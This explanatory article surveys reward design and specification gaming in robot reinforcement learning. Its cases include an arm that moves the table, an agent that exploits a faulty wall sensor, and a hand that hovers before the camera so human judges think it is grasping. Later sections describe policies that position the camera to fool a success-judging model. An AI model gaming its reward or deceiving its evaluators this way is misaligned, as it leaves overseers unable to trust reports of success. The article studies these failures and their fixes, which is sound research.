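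The paper's other approach kept the reward simple and changed where the episodes started. A controller that had already learned the task ran for a random number of steps before the learner took over the arm, so some episodes began with the gripper approaching the brick and others with the brick almost in place. From the late starting points, even clumsy movements sometimes ended in a stack, and the learner could then learn to reach those points from earlier ones.

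With these starting positions, a reward of 1 only for stacked bricks was enough. All the agents learned a reliable policy within about 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots. Without the grasping rewards, they could not earn reward from the brick's height and had no reason to hold on to it. But the method needs a person or an existing controller that can demonstrate the task, and the million steps don't include the experience used to train that controller.

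Popov and colleagues did their study in simulation. They acknowledge that a real robot might need extra instruments to locate the bricks, but report that early tests on the physical arm matched the simulation well. DeepMind later returned to stacking, using objects with more awkward shapes. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) combined reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a policy that relies on cameras learns to copy one that has already mastered the task.

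### An arm that moved the table

Rewarding only the finished task solved the problems with the intermediate rewards, but the program still needs some measurement to decide whether the task is finished. *Specification Gaming Examples*, crediting a 2018 bug report by Chopra, describes a simulated arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead.

The task was FetchPush, one of a set of robot tasks released by the AI company OpenAI. In the current version, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Push*, an arm with a closed gripper has 50 steps, or two seconds, to push the block to a target. The arm receives a reward of −1 at each step when the block is more than 5 cm from the target, and 0 otherwise. The program measures both positions in global coordinates, meaning relative to the room rather than the table.

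If the target is 12 cm to the left of the block, the arm can push the block 12 cm to the left or drag the whole table that far with the block on it. The distance to the target falls to zero either way, and if each takes 20 steps, each earns −20. The reward has no term for the table, and the 25 numbers the policy receives about the gripper and the block do not include the table's position.

OpenAI had good reasons for choosing such a simple reward. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* lists what a more detailed reward for stacking blocks would have to include, such as whether the arm approaches the block in the correct orientation and whether the block is off the ground. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, which introduced the new tasks, also offers a distance-based reward but recommends the all-or-nothing one as more realistic for robotics. Neither reward would discourage the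 arm from moving the table, because both depend only on the distance between the block and the target.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method the arm used to learn from this sparse reward. When an attempt fails, the learner also stores it as if the place where the block ended up had been the target. A push that misses by 10 cm then becomes a successful example of reaching a different target, so the learner gets useful feedback from its first attempts. The same relabelling may have encouraged the arm to move the table, because an attempt that jolted the table and shifted the block would also have been stored as a success, even if the gripper had never touched the block.

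Measuring the target relative to the table would remove the benefit of carrying the block along, but it can create a different loophole. Irpan describes a friend's simulated arm that had to reach a point above a table. The point was defined relative to the table, which was not fixed in place. The arm hit the table so hard that the table fell over, and the target point happened to land next to the end of the arm. In the pushing task, an arm could likewise jerk the table out from under the block. Fixing the table to the floor prevents all of these tricks without changing the reward.

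The evidence for the FetchPush case is weaker than for the stacking arm, because it comes from a bug report and a one-sentence summary with no training details or success rates. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also mentions the moved table, but its source is the same list. The documented reward makes the behaviour easy to understand, and anyone with a movable table in the simulator could test it.

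### A wall sensor that stayed on

Popov and colleagues suggested that a real robot could detect a finished stack with a contact sensor on the second brick. That would avoid measuring the positions of both bricks, but the result would depend on how the sensor worked. A simulated task from 2019 had a similar arrangement with a faulty sensor.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, tested a learning program called R2D3 on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent, which was not a model of a real robot, had a first-person view and moved objects with an invisible hand. In the task called Wall Sensor Stack, it started in a small room with two blocks and a sensor on the wall. A door stayed open only while one of the blocks was touching the sensor. Behind the door was a large apple, and collecting it earned the reward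 and ended the episode.

The agent could not hold a block against the sensor and walk through the door at the same time. The designers expected it to stack the blocks so that the upper one rested against the sensor, as the human demonstrators did. R2D3 instead pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after contact ended. The agent could then leave the block and collect the apple.

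The reward was sound, since the agent did have to collect the apple. The fault was in the simulated sensor that controlled the door. The team had collected 100 human demonstrations of the task, but none of them used the trick. The best results came when only about one in 256 training samples was from a demonstration and the rest were from the agent's own experience. The demonstrations led the agent to the blocks and the sensor, and it could then discover the trick through its own attempts.

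R2D3 also discounted later rewards (γ = 0.997), so an agent that has learned both methods will prefer pressing the block to stacking it if pressing takes fewer steps.

Gulcehre and colleagues observed the behaviour and identified the bug, so there is little doubt that it happened. It is less clear how often an agent would find the bug. They trained five agents on this task with different random starting values, and one learned quickly while the other four made no progress. After fixing the sensor, they confirmed that the agent could learn to stack the blocks properly, still guided by the reward and the demonstrations.

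## Rewards for feet, joints and fingers

The reward for the arm that stacked Duplo bricks depended on where a brick ended up, not on how the arm's joints moved. Walking robots and robot hands usually need more guidance. A legged robot can reach a requested speed by hopping, shuffling or sliding its feet, and a hand can strike a drum by swinging the whole arm. Designers therefore also attach rewards and penalties to feet, joints and fingertips. Each one discourages some movements but still allows others.

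### A six-legged robot that walked on its elbows

A well-known surprise involving foot contact came from an evolutionary search, not from reinforcement learning. Such a search makes randomly altered copies of existing controllers and keeps the ones that score best. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used one to build a large collection of different gaits for a six-legged robot, so that if a leg broke, the robot could try a few and find one that still worked.

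Thirty-six numbers defined each gait. The program simulated the gait for five seconds and scored it by the distance covered in a set direction. It categorized the gait by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, with five levels for each foot (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). Six feet with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 categories, and the program kept the fastest gait it had found in each. After 40 million trials, it had filled about 13,000 of them.

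One category was for gaits with no foot contact. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects first-hand accounts from researchers including Cully, reports that the team thought this category was impossible to fill. The search filled it with a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count.

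Foot contact did not affect a gait's score, only which category it belonged to. The fastest gait won in the zero-contact category, and the program checked only the feet, so the robot could use its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class the elbow walk as a valid solution and not as the result of a badly specified score. That seems right, since the team had asked for variety. The collection of gaits also worked as planned. After four kinds of leg damage, the physical robot typically found a usable gait in about a minute. But a designer who rewarded jumping by checking that no foot touched the ground would have rewarded the elbow walk too.

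### Creatures that fell over instead of jumping

An evolutionary search can also change the body. Krcah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, evolved simulated creatures together with the neural networks that controlled them. When two creatures bred, the offspring began as a copy of the higher-scoring parent, so a body that exploited the score could spread quickly.

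Lehman and colleagues describe how Krcah bred creatures to jump. Each creature's score was at first the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some tall towers that never moved. If the centre of gravity is halfway up, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm scores 14.5 cm, while a motionless 40 cm tower scores 20 cm.

Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some very tall creatures scored almost ten times as high as before. These creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. With a 70 cm pole, the foot can rise by up to about 70 cm, compared with 7 cm for a real jump. Measuring the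 lowest point of the whole body at each moment would have removed most of this advantage, because the head is near the ground while the foot is in the air.

Karl Sims had a similar problem in 1994 with simulated creatures that were supposed to travel over land. The score was their average ground speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before its movement counted.

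### The terms of a walking reward

Engineers who train a physical robot usually fix its body in advance, which rules out these tricks. The robot can still move its joints in many ways, so they build the reward from a list of terms. The table gives seven from *Bridge the Gap* (2025), which trains a four-legged robot to walk on a bridge that moves up and down. The last two columns give the usual reason for such a term and a likely result of weighting it too heavily.

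| Term | Weight | Movement it discourages | Likely result of too much weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the requested horizontal speed | 2.0 | Standing still, drifting | Rushing over ground that needs care |
| Vertical speed of the body (penalty) | 2.0 | Bouncing | Trouble with steps and jumps |
| Squared joint torques (penalty) | 0.0002 | Straining the motors | Standing still |
| Change between successive commands (penalty) | 0.01 | Trembling, jerky joints | Small steps and dragging feet |
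| Time each foot spends in the air | 0.1 | Badly timed steps | A fixed rhythm that suits only some ground |
| Collisions (penalty) | 1.0 | Knocking legs against things | Refusing to approach obstacles |
| Distance from normal body height (penalty) | 30.0 | Crouching | Trouble ducking or climbing |

Each weight multiplies a different kind of quantity, so the sizes of the weights can't be compared directly. A robot loses 30 × 0.1² = 0.3 points per step if its body is 10 cm too low. It loses nearly as many, 0.28, if its squared torques add up to 1,400, although the torque weight is 150,000 times smaller.

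The speed term is 2 × exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the error in metres per second. A perfect match earns 2 points, an error of 0.5 earns 0.74, and an error of 1 earns 0.04. Most of the other terms are penalties, so the robot has to earn enough from the speed term to outweigh the penalties for moving.

The penalty on changing commands discourages large steady movements as well as trembling. Suppose a joint command rises by 0.1 at every step, as it might while a leg swings forward. The squared change is 0.01 per step, the same as for a command that trembles up and down by 0.1. Penalising the difference between successive changes separates the two movements, because that difference is 0 for the steady swing and 0.2 in size for the tremor.

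*Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty of this second kind for a robot with a wheel on the end of each leg. When the researchers removed it together with a new term for leg effort, all three training runs produced a robot that rolled on its wheels and did not step. Because they removed both terms at once, the result does not show how much either contributed.

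Designers use air-time terms to regulate stepping, but they disagree about how. *SSR* (2026), which trains humanoids, subtracts 2 points for each second beyond 0.4 that a foot spends in the air, so a 0.6-second step loses 0.4 points. The penalty applies only when the foot lands, so a robot can hold a foot up without losing points until it comes down. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) instead rewards either the time the standing foot has been on the ground or the time the other foot has been in the air, whichever is shorter. A hop with both feet earns nothing under this rule, and quick shuffling earns little. But a robot balancing on one leg could earn the reward without going anywhere, so the term applies only when the robot has a command to move.

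Some reward terms target one unwanted movement. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) adds a term to a simulated one-legged robot's reward to prevent "back knee locomotion", in which the knee presumably bends the wrong way. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) has separate penalties for sliding feet, sideways forces that indicate stumbling, and having both feet off the ground.

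### When the robot stops or runs too fast

In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90 cm humanoid in simulation to walk at a requested speed over difficult ground. A policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of stepping stones and narrow beams because stopping avoided a fall, and the speed reward never overcame this tendency.

The shape of the speed reward helps explain the problem. Under the formula in *Bridge the Gap*, a robot asked to move at 1 metre per second earns only 0.08 points per step for moving at 0.1 metres per second, against 0.04 for standing still. That gain is small relative to the risk of a fall. Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 points whenever the forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the requested speed. The robot could then slow down for an obstacle and keep the bonus, but lost it by stopping.

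They considered the more common remedy of rewarding progress towards a goal, but their robot could not track its position. Such a reward can also make a robot move too fast. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, trained a four-legged robot for an obstacle course with a reward for moving towards the next goal. It ran on average 41% faster than requested. They think the goal reward was probably responsible, because the robot could earn the maximum reward by heading almost straight for the goal faster than requested.

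Each repair adds another weight to choose. According to Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, rewards for humanoids have often had 20 or more terms, which makes tuning difficult and can make training brittle. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten. They kept terms for speed tracking, foot height, normal posture, sensible foot placement, an upright torso, smooth commands and not falling. After 15 minutes of training on one graphics card, their policies could walk on rough ground despite pushes, and they worked on two models of physical humanoid.

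Removing a reward term and retraining shows how much the term contributes. *PGTT* (2025) did this with a four-legged robot on stairs with 7 cm steps. The success rate fell from 83.4% to 75.5% without a reward for moving the feet in a set rhythm, but only to 82.6% without a penalty on foot contact.

### A penalty that makes standing still the best policy

A torque penalty can also stop a robot, even on flat ground with no risk of falling. Suppose a robot with the speed reward from *Bridge the Gap* receives a request for 1 metre per second. Suppose also that its squared joint torques add up to 400 when it stands and rise by 1,000 for each metre per second of speed v. With a torque weight w, and no other terms, its reward per step is:

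2 × exp(−(1 − v)²/0.25) − w × (400 + 1000v)

| Speed (metres per second) | Reward with w = 0.0002 (published weight) | Reward with w = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | −1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | −1.96 |
| 0.8 | 1.46 | −1.90 |
| 1.0 | 1.72 | −2.20 |

With the published weight, the robot earns the most reward by walking at about the requested speed. Once the weight is more than a little over ten times that value, it earns the most by standing still.

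Under the larger weight, even standing still loses points at every step. With γ = 0.99, standing still forever has a return of about −116. If a fall ends the episode without a penalty, the robot does better to fall immediately, for a return close to 0. Designers guard against this by rewarding the robot for staying up or penalizing it for falling. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives 1 point for each step the robot survives. That would not be enough here, because standing would still lose 0.16 points per step. A single 200-point penalty for a fall, the weight that *Touch Dreaming* uses, would make standing still the best policy again, but neither measure would make the robot walk.

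Seo and colleagues start with light penalties and increase them as the robot's episodes get longer, so that the robot can first learn to stay upright and walk. This makes learning easier but does not change which policy is best under the final weights.

A weight that suits one robot can also be far too large for another. The robot that Gagné-Labelle and colleagues trained had squared torques averaging about 14,000 on the obstacle course. With the weight from *Bridge the Gap*, the penalty would be 2.8 points per step, more than the 2 points available for perfect speed. *SSR* partly avoids this problem by dividing each joint's torque by the joint's maximum. It then averages the squared ratios and multiplies by 0.6, so the penalty cannot exceed 0.6 while the joints stay within their limits.

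### A hand that drums with its fingers

In manipulation, designers may need to stop an arm from doing work meant for the fingers. Fang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DexDrummer*, trained robot arms in simulation to play drums with sticks. Each arm had seven joints and carried a hand with twenty more. The reward had these terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fingertips touching the stick | 1.0 |
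| Thumb and index finger close to the centre of the stick | 1.0 |
| Arm torques and joint speeds (penalty) | 0.03 |
| Stick close to a planned path, while the hand holds it | 2.0 |
| Hitting the drum at the right time | 1.0 |

The last term measures the task most directly, but it is sparse, and the learner discounted future rewards heavily, with γ = 0.8. The policy acted 20 times a second, so a drum hit one second away counted for only 0.8²⁰, or about 1% of its value. The path term compensates by giving a reward at every step for moving the stick correctly.

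The fingertip term is roughly exp(−1/n), where n is the number of fingertips on the stick. One fingertip earns 0.37 points, two earn 0.61 and five earn 0.82, so each extra finger adds less than the one before. The term helps the hand get hold of the stick, but with too much weight it might make the hand grip with every finger all the time, and drumming needs the fingers to move. At 120 beats per minute, the trained hand used its last three fingers to drag the stick downwards for the upstroke. At 240, it pressed with them to make a faster downstroke, much as human drummers do.

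The reward included the arm penalty because large arm movements early in training can prevent the learner from discovering precise finger control. If the penalty is too large, it could keep the arm from reaching the next drum. It penalizes torque as well as movement, so an arm holding up its own weight incurs a penalty even when it is motionless.

Fang and colleagues tested finger control on a fast single-drum exercise. The policy trained to use its fingers followed the planned stick path more accurately than an arm-driven one, and its advantage grew with the tempo. It also used much less energy, while the arm-driven policy moved into awkward and potentially dangerous positions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the arm penalty, though, because the arm-driven policy also lacked a change made to the finger-driven policy's training procedure.

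During training, the stick often came to rest on the drum, which blocked the small finger movements that the hand needed to practise. Fang and colleagues therefore switched off contact between the stick and the drum for the first 10,000 steps, so the hand could learn to follow the path in free space. Without this period, path errors were much higher at every tempo except 240 beats per minute, where the stick needs to rise only slightly between hits.

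On a physical arm with a cymbal and a drum pad, the policy played its training song and a longer version perfectly. But it could not play songs with several drums at human speed, and Fang and colleagues had to slow the simulated two-handed songs by a factor of three.

### Limits instead of penalties

A designer who only wants to keep a joint's torque below a safe value does not really want to trade torque against speed. Constrained reinforcement learning separates the two. The designer sets a limit d on a cost, such as average squared torque, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return that keeps the cost C within the limit. A common method is to maximise:

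return − λ × (C − d)

λ acts as a penalty weight that the algorithm tunes automatically, raising it while the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. In the example above, walking at full speed needs a squared torque of 1,400, so a limit of 1,500 would allow it and leave the robot no reason to stand still.

The designer still has to choose the limit and decide whether to apply it to every step or only to the average. With a limit of 1,100 at every step, the robot could walk at 0.7 metres per second and earn 1.40 points per step from the speed term. If the limit applied only to the average, the robot could walk at 0.85 metres per second for 82% of the time and stand still for the rest. This would earn an average of 1.51 points per step, ignoring the effects of starting and stopping, so the best policy would be to walk in bursts.

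Constraints can also act as terminations. Breaking a limit then ends the episode, sometimes only with a certain probability, and the robot loses any reward it could still have earned. Chen and colleagues treat falling over this way. When the body tilts more than 63° from upright, the episode has a 1% chance of ending at each step, so the robot has about 100 steps, or two seconds, to recover.

A higher probability of ending the episode makes the limit stricter. A robot that earns 2 points per step forever has a return of 200 with γ = 0.99. If it is always breaking a limit, a 1% chance of ending at each step cuts the return to about 100, and a 10% chance cuts it to about 18. The method relies on the robot having reward to lose. If the robot loses points at every step, as in the right-hand column of the torque table, ending the episode early increases its return.

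Chen and colleagues also ended episodes when the torso touched something with a force above 1 newton or the body accelerated at more than 40 metres per second squared. At any time, a random tenth of the simulated robots were exempt from these two limits, to make the experience more varied. The final policy walked over stepping stones and vaulted boxes on the physical humanoid.

*Blind Dexterity* used similar limits for a humanoid that had to find a football by touch and trap it under one foot. Its episodes ended if the robot fell, pushed the ball too far away or pressed on it too hard. In simulation the policies succeeded in 92.9% of trials on average, where success meant more than one second of contact between foot and ball. Both projects also used ordinary reward terms, so their results do not show how much the limits contributed.

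A limit also doesn't specify how the robot should move within it. The elbow-walking robot kept to a limit of zero foot contact. Seo and colleagues end an episode when any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground, which would have ruled out the elbow walk. But Chen and colleagues' humanoid has to plant a hand on a box to vault over it, so extending the rule to obstacles would forbid a movement they wanted.

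### Copying recorded movement

A designer can show the robot a good movement instead of listing unwanted ones. In motion imitation, the designer fits a recording of a person's movement to the robot's body and rewards the robot for matching it from moment to moment. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid this way to perform a dance lasting more than two minutes, lift a box and push an object, all on physical hardware.

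The reward in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* still has many parts. It gives up to 0.5 points for matching the height of the body and up to 1 point each for matching the positions, rotations, speeds and turning rates of the body's parts. It also keeps penalties for jerky commands and for joints at the end of their range. The designer has to choose the weights and how quickly each reward falls as the error grows.

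Averaging over the body can hide an important mistake. The position term is exp(−m/0.09), where m is the average squared error in square metres. If 13 of 14 body parts match exactly and one hand is 30 cm out of place, m = 0.09/14 and the robot still earns 0.93 out of a possible 1. In a dance this may not matter, but in a vault the hand would miss the box. Chen and colleagues added a separate reward for the part that has to make contact, either the wrist, elbow or pelvis depending on the movement.

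The recording can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues took their movements from short internet videos, and the reconstructed figures had hands that sank into the obstacle and knees that passed through its edge. They trained a simulated robot to follow the flawed movement while obeying the laws of physics, and used the result as a corrected recording. They then repeated the process, raising the obstacle by 5 to 10 cm each time, and extended one climbing movement from a 45 cm obstacle to a 75 cm one.

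Matching a recording does not guarantee that the robot completes the task. When Chen and colleagues trained one policy on many obstacles, it could satisfy the imitation reward and still drift away without crossing, so they added a reward for approaching a point just beyond the obstacle. The recordings also covered only the crossing, not the approach or the exit. Before further training on when to use each skill, the walking policy tried to walk through a tall obstacle.

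## Rewards judged through a camera

A recording gives a robot a movement to copy, but for many tasks only the result matters. People can often recognise the right result without being able to write a formula for it. Designers therefore sometimes have people watch the robot and judge the result, or train a neural network on example images to judge it. Either can judge wrongly, and the robot then learns from an incorrect reward.

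### Why designers give up on a formula

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, give a typical formula for an arm that has to push a block to a goal:

reward = −0.2 × (distance from arm to block) − (distance from block to goal)

A simulator supplies both distances, but a physical robot would need extra equipment to track the block.

Some tasks can't be specified by a position alone. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that had to drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles. When the reward was based on the gripper's distance from its final position, the arm moved the gripper there in a straight line and failed, because no straight path drapes the cloth.

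Formulas also take time to write. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers spent two hours on a reward that multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor for height, joint power and backward speed. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human judgements, which a person gave in less than an hour.

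### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method behind that second backflip. It trains a reward model and a policy side by side:

1. The policy controls the robot, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the robot's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks one clip as better, calls them equal or answers "can't tell".
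3. The program refits the reward model to all the choices so far, and the cycle continues.

The model predicts a reward for each time step. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the method assumes that a person will choose the first with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate each one's chance of winning. P is 0.5 when the two clips' totals are equal, 0.73 when the first clip is ahead by 1 point, and 0.95 when it is ahead by 3.

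Fitting adjusts the model to minimize the sum of −log P over the choices people made. If the first clip's total is higher by 1 and the person picks that clip, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks the other clip, the loss is 1.31, and the fitting pushes the two totals towards the opposite order.

People also make careless mistakes, even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random, which changes the probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. This limits the loss from any single answer to about 3, whereas a wrong click on a pair 10 points apart would otherwise give a loss of 10.

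The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 comparisons each. A comparison took three to five seconds, so each task needed about 45 minutes of human time. The trained robots did nearly as well as robots that learned from the true reward, although the results with human judges come from a single run per task. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human judgements worked better than simulated judgements based on the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

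The original tasks also penalised large joint torques. Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because a person watching a video cannot see torque. A robot trained this way could strain its motors without losing any reward, as long as the strain was not visible in the video.

### A hand that hovered in front of the object

In another simulated task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reports that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The people comparing clips judged by appearance, and the reward model learned to reward placing the hand there.

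A single camera gives little information about depth because everything along one line of sight lands on the same spot in the image. If the object is 100 cm from the camera and the hand hovers 10 cm in front of it, the hand looks only about 11% larger than it would at the object, which is easy to miss in a clip lasting a second or two.

The hand could learn to hover even if people did not prefer hovering to grasping. If they could not tell the two apart and chose each half the time, the formula would fit their choices best when both had the same total reward. Hovering is much easier than closing the fingers around an object, so the hand would learn it first and get no more reward for grasping.

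In the robot tasks of the published paper, the reward model receives the simulator's readings, while only the person watches the video. Better measurements would not have helped, because even a model given the exact gap between hand and object would learn from the person's answers that the gap did not matter. More comparisons through the same camera would have reinforced this.

The "can't tell" button offers little protection either, because the program discards pairs marked that way, so the robot would not be penalized for a hover that confused people. For a pendulum task, Christiano and colleagues told their judges that an upright pendulum in view was better than one that had left the picture, but such a rule works only when people notice that something is hidden.

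OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, without changing the learning method. If people then chose the real grasp over the hover nine times out of ten, the best-fitting reward for the grasp would be about 2.2 points higher (the natural logarithm of 9, ignoring the allowance for random answers).

The evidence for this case is first-hand but limited. OpenAI's post describes it in a sentence and a short animation, and does not report the number of comparisons or the success rate before or after the fix. Later accounts often attribute the case to Christiano and colleagues' paper, which does not mention the hand.

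### A pose that scored 1.0

Comparing clips takes a person's attention throughout training. A less demanding approach is to collect images of the finished task, train a classifier to tell them from other images, and use its output as the reward. The classifier gives a probability p that an image shows success. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), the paper that Singh's article summarises, uses log p as the reward, which is 0 at p = 1, −0.7 at p = 0.5 and −4.6 at p = 0.01.

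Singh describes an arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm moved into what Singh calls a "peculiar" position, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. That score gave the arm the highest possible reward, so touching the object again could not increase it.

The classifier had learned to separate the goal images from one set of failures, none of which resembled the arm's strange pose. A neural network still produces a score for unfamiliar images, and that score may be high for no good reason. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one unfamiliar pose in a thousand. A person checking a hundred images would probably find no mistake, but an arm that tries 10,000 poses will come across about ten that are wrongly accepted. Reinforcement learning then makes the arm return to whichever of these it can reach most easily.

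To prevent this with a fixed classifier, a person would have to supply examples of every kind of failure the robot might produce. In simulation, Fu and colleagues tested the common shortcut of using images or states from a randomly moving robot as the failures. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials, with log p as the reward at every step.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Classifier retrained on the policy's own behaviour | True reward, 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere |
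|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot crawling to a goal 3 metres away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot ended up almost as far from the goal as it had started. The retrained classifier worked better than the true reward on the two harder tasks. The true reward is sparse, but the classifier's probability can rise as the robot gets closer to the goal, so it also works as a shaping reward.

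### Training against the policy's own failures

The retraining method is called VICE, short for the title of Fu and colleagues' paper. A person supplies only examples of success, and the robot supplies the failures:

1. The program starts with an untrained policy and an untrained classifier.
2. The policy controls the robot for a while, and the program labels everything the robot reaches as a failure.
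3. The program trains the classifier to tell these states from the person's examples of success.
4. The policy trains on the updated classifier's output.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the classifier can no longer tell the robot's states from the person's examples.

If the arm finds a pose that wrongly scores 1.0, images of that pose enter the next round as failures. The pose's score then falls, and the arm has to try something else.

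The obvious worry is that the program also labels the robot's real successes as failures. Simplifying a little, suppose that a kind of state makes up a share g of the person's examples and a share q of the robot's own states. A well-trained classifier that sees equal numbers of both gives it the score

p = g / (g + q)

The strange pose never appears among the person's examples, so g = 0 and its score is 0, however often the arm adopts it. For the finished task, g = 1. If the robot gets there 5% of the time, the score is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If the robot is always there, the score drops to 0.5, still far above the strange pose's 0. The wrong labels lower the reward for success without raising the reward for any failure.

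This argument depends on having many examples of success. Fu and colleagues used 10,000 for the pushing task. With only a few dozen, a classifier could memorise the person's images and reject new successes that look slightly different. Singh and colleagues therefore had the program occasionally pick the images from the robot's recent experience that the classifier scores highest and ask a person to mark each one as a success or a failure. Confirmed successes join the goal images. These high-scoring images are the most useful ones to ask about because each is either a real success that the classifier can learn from or the kind of mistake that the policy would exploit.

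The team tested the combined method on a physical Sawyer arm, which had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape the cloth over the box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Each task began with about 80 images of successful outcomes. Learning then took one to four hours and 25 to 75 questions, with the mug task at the low end of both. The trained arm succeeded in every trial of all three tasks, while a policy that learned from an ordinary fixed classifier never succeeded.

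Judging by images had another advantage in the bookshelf task. The shelf had several empty slots, and any of them would do. A reward for approaching one chosen slot would have sent the arm past nearer ones, but the classifier accepted all of them, and the arm usually used the nearest.

Three tasks on one arm are a small sample, and the strange pose comes from a different task. Singh does not say whether the arm in that task was physical or simulated. But the 0% results on the physical arm suggest that a fixed classifier's weakness is not limited to simulation.

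### Bad views and missing examples

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) distinguish errors in the human feedback used to train a reward model from errors in how the model generalises. The hovering hand was a feedback error. People gave wrong answers because of what the camera showed them, so the remedy was a better view. Singh's arm was a generalisation error, since anyone could see from the image that the object was not on the marker, but the classifier's training data had no such image.

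A designer can tell the two apart by showing the high-scoring images to a careful person. If the person spots the failure, adding the image to the training data should help, but if the person is also fooled, new labels will repeat the mistake. VICE would probably not have fixed the hovering hand problem, because an image that looks like a grasp is hard to separate from images of real grasps, whoever labels it.

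Learning from people's choices can suffer from missing examples too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model covered only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Asking for new comparisons throughout training prevents this, for the same reason that retraining does in VICE.

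### Success detectors since 2024

Robots that train in the real world now often use a classifier to judge success at each task, and researchers expect it to make mistakes. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a person operates the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The team then adds images of cases the classifier gets wrong until it is more than 95% accurate. Robots trained this way reached 100% success on every task in the paper, including inserting memory cards and fitting a timing belt. A person watched the training and took over when the robot got stuck, which probably also kept it from learning to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

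Even a small error rate matters when the classifier scores every frame. A robot that checks for success ten times a second makes 100 checks in a ten-second attempt. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, 63% of failed attempts would earn a reward at some point. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that a classifier with 95% precision on recorded data still made many errors in live training, so they retrain it whenever they add corrected labels.

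*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) instead collects images for its classifier before the robot starts training, about 1,500 of success and 3,000 of failure, including deliberate near misses such as a part that is almost fully inserted. The robot gets its reward only when the classifier's score is above 0.85, and the classifier stays fixed during training.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the errors that a fixed classifier can still make when the lighting changes. The robot gets a reward when a person confirms success or when the classifier's score stays high for several frames in a row. If single-frame errors were independent, requiring three frames would cut a 1% error rate to one in a million. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real gain is smaller, and a pose that the classifier consistently mistakes for success would still earn a reward. The program also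 updates the classifier during training, but only a person's confirmation can add an example of success. Everything else counts as a weak example of failure, much as in VICE, so the classifier cannot reinforce its own false positives. However, successes that the person forgets to confirm make it too strict.

All of these detectors need new images for each task, so some researchers now use a single general-purpose model as the judge. The older problems remain. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes policies that learned to position the camera or the objects so that a general model reported success. In *CriticHack* (2026), training a robot with such models as judges made it open both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often.

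## Vision-language models as the source of reward

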